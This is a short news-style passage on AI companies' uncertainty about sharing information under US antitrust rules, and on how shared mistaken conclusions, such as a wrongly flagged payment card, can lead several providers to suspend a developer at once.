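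AI companies are unsure how much information they may share with each other under American antitrust rules, which restrict agreements between competitors, The Slop reported, citing people familiar with the discussions. The companies would like clearer guidance from the government.

Sharing information can also spread mistakes. If one company wrongly links a small developer's payment card to a proxy network and shares the card details, several companies may suspend the developer on the same day, each taking the others' action as confirmation. Providers can reduce this risk by sharing evidence rather than conclusions, checking it against their own records before they act, and telling each other when an appeal succeeds.
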